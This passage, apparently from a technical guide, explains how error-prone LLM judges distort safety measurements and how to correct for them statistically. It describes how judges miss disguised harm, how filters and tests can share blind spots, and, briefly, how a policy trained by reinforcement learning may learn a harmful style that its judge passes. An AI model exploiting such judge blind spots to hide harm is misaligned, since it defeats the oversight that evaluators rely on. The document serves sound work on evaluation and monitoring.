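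### The same judge misses the same harm

Consider again the judge that misses 10% of obvious harm and 90% of disguised harm, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. Suppose 4% of the trained model's responses contain disguised harm and the rest are harmless. The judge catches a tenth of the harmful responses, which is 0.4% of all responses, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 96%, which is 4.8%, so it flags 5.2% in total. It would flag 5.0% of responses from a model that produced no harmful ones. That difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to detect reliably in a test of 2,000 responses, where chance alone can move the figure by a percentage point either way.

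The harmful examples that remain in the training data after filtering are the ones the judge missed. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that judges share many errors, so a second judge used to test the trained model may miss the same harm.

A test can also fail to report a harm that its judge noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's food-ordering chatbot, which is not a safety system but has the same kind of automated test. The test failed none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, yet the test again failed none. The judge's scoring form had no category for most of these defects, so the judge filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The final pass or fail depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's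 scores. A developer should therefore put some known harmful responses through the whole test and confirm that they change the reported number.

### Correcting a measured rate

As before, the judge flags a fraction α + Jh of the responses if a fraction h is harmful. Solving for h gives

true rate = (observed rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge with an α of 5% and a β of 20% flags 6% of a model's responses, the estimated rate of harm is (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 1.3%, so most of the flags are false alarms.

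When harm is rare, the answer depends heavily on α and only slightly on β.

| α | β | Estimated harm when the judge flags 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 6% | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

Measuring a false positive rate (α) of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labeled harmless responses. Even then, the estimated rate of harmful responses could be from 0.7% to 2.0%, before accounting for sampling error in the 6% of responses that the judge flagged.

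If α is above the observed rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero when using the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. In a safety test, that zero would mean only that the judge can't distinguish the model from a harmless one. The study's judge raised 3 false alarms on 94 labeled pairs, so the 95% Wilson interval for its α runs from about 1% to 9%. To carry this uncertainty into the final estimate, the researchers resampled the error rates along with the papers. A developer should do the same, because an interval that treats α and β as exact is too narrow.

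The correction can't fix a test like the chatbot company's, because when the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

### Why old error rates mislead

A judge's error rates can change with the model that writes the responses, so a correction that reuses the old rates can be badly wrong.

Suppose the old model gives harmful responses 2% of the time. The judge, with its usual error rates, flags 6.5% of its responses, and the correction recovers the 2%. The new model gives harmful responses 1% of the time, but it adds more warnings about danger, which this judge tends to flag, so the judge's false positive rate α rises to 7%. The judge now flags 7.7% of responses. Using the old error rates, the correction gives 3.6%, so the developer would conclude that the rate of harmful responses had nearly doubled, even though it had halved.

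In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In mathematics, the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, one corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. The bias from shared error rates is proportional to 1/J, so it is larger when the judge is weak. In a simulation with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared rates was worse than not correcting.

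Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since a small sample may not reveal a real difference.

The safer course is to have people label a random sample of the new model's responses. In principle, this works even for disguised harm. In the first example, fresh labels would show that β is 90%, so J is 0.05, and the correction would turn the observed 5.2% into the true 4%. But with J that small, overestimating α by 0.1 percentage points would roughly halve the corrected estimate.

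Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the same fresh labels but starts from the human result:

estimated harm = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate in the full test − judge's flag rate in the sample).

Suppose people find that 2% of a labeled sample is harmful. The judge flags 7% of that sample but 6% of the full test, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of harmful outputs than the full test. With λ = 0.5, the estimate falls by half of that one-point gap, to 1.5%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference about 95% of the time at every value of J.

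### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Before releasing a model, a developer may only need to know whether its rate of harm is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge. With L as the limit, it works as follows:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's responses, and the judge labels the same sample.
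2. The developer estimates α and β by comparing the two sets of labels.
3. The judge labels a much larger sample of N responses.
4. The developer calculates T = α + J × L, the share the judge should flag if the model is exactly at the limit.
5. The developer subtracts a margin for chance and approves the model only if the judge's flag rate is below the result.

For a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit, the cutoff is

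T − 1.645 × √[T(1 − T)/N + L²β(1 − β)/n_harmful + (1 − L)²α(1 − α)/n_harmless],

where n_harmful and n_harmless count the two kinds of response in the human-labeled sample. The first term under the root covers chance in the large sample. The other two cover uncertainty in β and α, so the test becomes stricter when there are fewer human labels.

Suppose people label 1,000 responses and find 15 harmful. The judge missed 3 of those 15 and wrongly flagged 49 of the other 985, so its miss rate β is 20% and its false-positive rate α is about 5%. It then flags 6% of 20,000 responses from the trained model. If the limit is 5%, a model exactly at the limit would have an expected flag rate T of 8.75%. Allowing for sampling error lowers the cutoff to 7.3%, so the model passes. If the limit is 2%, T is 6.5% and the cutoff is 5.3%, so the model fails, even though its estimated rate of harmful responses,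 corrected for the judge's errors, is only 1.3%.

Feng and colleagues prove that the risk of approving a model at or above the limit is at most the chosen 5%, plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. This guarantee holds despite systematic judge errors if the labeled sample comes from the same responses as the large sample, because the estimated β then reflects the model's actual mix of harm. The guarantee also assumes that the human labels are correct. The developer must choose the judge on separate data, since picking whichever judge looks best on the labeled sample raises the risk of wrongly approving a model.

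In experiments with toxic comments, hateful tweets and answers to prompts from SafeRLHF, the test kept wrong approvals within the 5% limit. With a good judge, it also approved acceptable models more often than a test using only the small human-labeled sample. Prediction-powered methods usually did even better. A version of the test given the judge's exact error rates did best, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty comes from estimating those rates.

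A judge doesn't always improve on the human labels, though. According to the paper, with large samples it does so only if

J² > [L²β(1 − β)/h + (1 − L)²α(1 − α)/(1 − h)] / [h(1 − h)],

where h is the model's true rate of harm. With a limit of 25%, as in the paper's simulations, and a true rate of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.52 for a judge with an α of 5% and a β of 20%. Its J² is 0.56, so it helps slightly. With a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1.5%, the right-hand side is 3.4, which no judge's J² could exceed. A judge with the same β would then need an α below about 0.5% to be worth using in this test. For rare harms, a developer with 1,000 human labels may do better to ignore the judge's 20,000.

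The guarantee is also weaker when harmful responses are rare, because the formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts. If the judge happens to catch all five harmful responses in a sample, the formula sets β to zero with no uncertainty. Feng and colleagues suggest exact intervals for such cases.

Estimates of α from small samples can be unstable. In one of the paper's examples, a judge flagged the mistakes of a hateful-tweet classifier that was wrong 41% of the time. The judge's estimated α was 53% with one sample of 25 human labels and 0% with another. With the first sample, the test wrongly put the classifier's error rate below 30%.

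### How much the choice of judge matters

Studies of safety methods often report a judge's verdicts without correcting for the judge's errors. Using a different judge can then change the size of an effect or even reverse its direction.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a small change to the weights of fine-tuned models, meant to make them safer. Three language models judged each response, and the majority decided the label. Across 275,966 responses, the three pairs of judges agreed on 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2%, and all three judges agreed on 22.4%. If each judge had chosen between the two labels by coin toss, each pair would have agreed about 50% of the time and all three about 25% of the time. Agreement below that level probably means that some judges favoured one label much more than others did.

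The table gives the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, depending on who judged the responses. A positive number means the method made the models safer.

| Fine-tuned versions of | Majority | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Gemma-3-4B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +12.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +0.3 | −3.8 | +2.5 |
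| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +1.2 | +7.0 | +4.3 |

Some of the difference in the first two rows may come from which models are included, because the single-judge figures leave out two of the eight Llama models and one of the four Qwen models. The third row doesn't have this problem, and one judge still reverses the result there.

Han and Takahashi prefer the majority vote, but they didn't have people label any responses, so nobody knows which column is most accurate. They also chose majority voting after seeing how five labeling rules affected the results. One of the rejected rules counted a response as safe if any judge did, and under that rule the gain in the first row would have been 26.6 points. A developer should choose the judge and the voting rule before seeing any results.

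The choice of test prompts can have a similar effect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics made it less harmful than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and more harmful on another.

Judging refusals is difficult too, because a response can sound helpful without answering the question. Kim and Kim compared three judges with human labels on 550 responses to harmless look-alikes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if people and a judge each call 80% of responses compliant, they would agree on 68% by chance, so actual agreement of 94% gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.81.

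| Judge | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B with a strict definition of compliance | 0.81 |
| WildGuard | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with the prompt used for harmful requests | 0.48 |

The first and last judges are the same model with different prompts. The last judge's prompt had reached 98% accuracy on 120 examples of compliance and refusal, but on look-alikes it often counted responses as compliant when they refused and then offered generic suggestions. A developer using that prompt would underestimate overrefusal.

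Even the 0.81 may not hold for other models, because all 550 responses came from one model, trained on explanations without refusal statements. Also, only one person labeled each response.

### Tracing a fault to the filter

The earlier overrefusal comparison, which trains models on the same human-labeled data with different errors, can also cover leaked harm. Suppose the data contain 10,000 harmless responses and 1,000 harmful ones, and the real judge has an α of 5% and a β of 20%.

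| Model | False alarms among the harmless responses | Misses among the harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Random false alarms | 500, spread evenly | None |
| Systematic false alarms | 500, nearly all about household chemicals | None |
| Random misses | None | 200, spread evenly |
| Systematic misses | None | 200, nearly all disguised harm |
| Real judge | The judge's own 500 | The judge's own 200 |

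The researcher then treats the flagged responses as the developer would, by deleting them or replacing them with refusals. All the models should have the same starting weights, number of examples and training steps. If the filter replaces responses with refusals, the researcher also needs the control model described earlier, trained on additional correct refusals.

Each version needs several training runs, each with a new random seed and, where possible, a new selection of errors. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between the averages of two versions with five runs each has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An 8-point difference would be clear, but reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take about 16 runs of each version.

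The test prompts should include ordinary harmless requests, similar requests with and without the feature that causes the systematic errors, and requests that elicit obvious or disguised harm. The filtering judge and an independent judge should both score every response. People should also label a random sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them, because α and β may differ between models.

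About 330 human labels per model are enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 12% from one of 20%. Distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 2% harm rate takes about 2,300. These figures don't account for variation between training runs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of the responses, since a judge can mistake incoherent text for harmful text.

For reinforcement learning, the researcher has to introduce the errors while the policy trains. The researcher can create random errors by reversing a fixed share of correct verdicts, as in the simulated judges of Wong and colleagues, or systematic errors by applying a rule, such as always passing one style of harmful response. The policy may learn to use that style, so people need to label samples from several points in training.

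| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every model, including the clean one, refuses more than the starting model | Correct refusals or fine-tuning itself, rather than judge errors |
| Random and systematic false alarms raise refusals about equally | The number of false alarms matters more than where they fall |
| Systematic false alarms raise refusals mainly on household chemicals | The model has learned the judge's pattern, so that topic needs relabeling |
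| People find more disguised harm after systematic misses, but the filtering judge sees no change | The filter and the test share a blind spot |
| A judge reports more harm, but people do not | The model's style has changed, and with it the judge's error rates |
| The real judge does more damage than any of the introduced errors | The judge has an error pattern that the researcher hasn't identified, or its false alarms and misses combine |
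| No version differs from the clean model | The effect is too small for this test, or the fault comes from elsewhere |

In the earlier example, the clean model refused 12% of harmless requests and the model trained on the real judge's verdicts refused 20%. Suppose the model trained with random false alarms refuses 15%. If the real judge's misses have no effect on refusals, 3 of the 8 additional percentage points would occur wherever the false alarms fell, and the other 5 come from their concentration on certain kinds of request. The developer should then start by relabeling those kinds of request.
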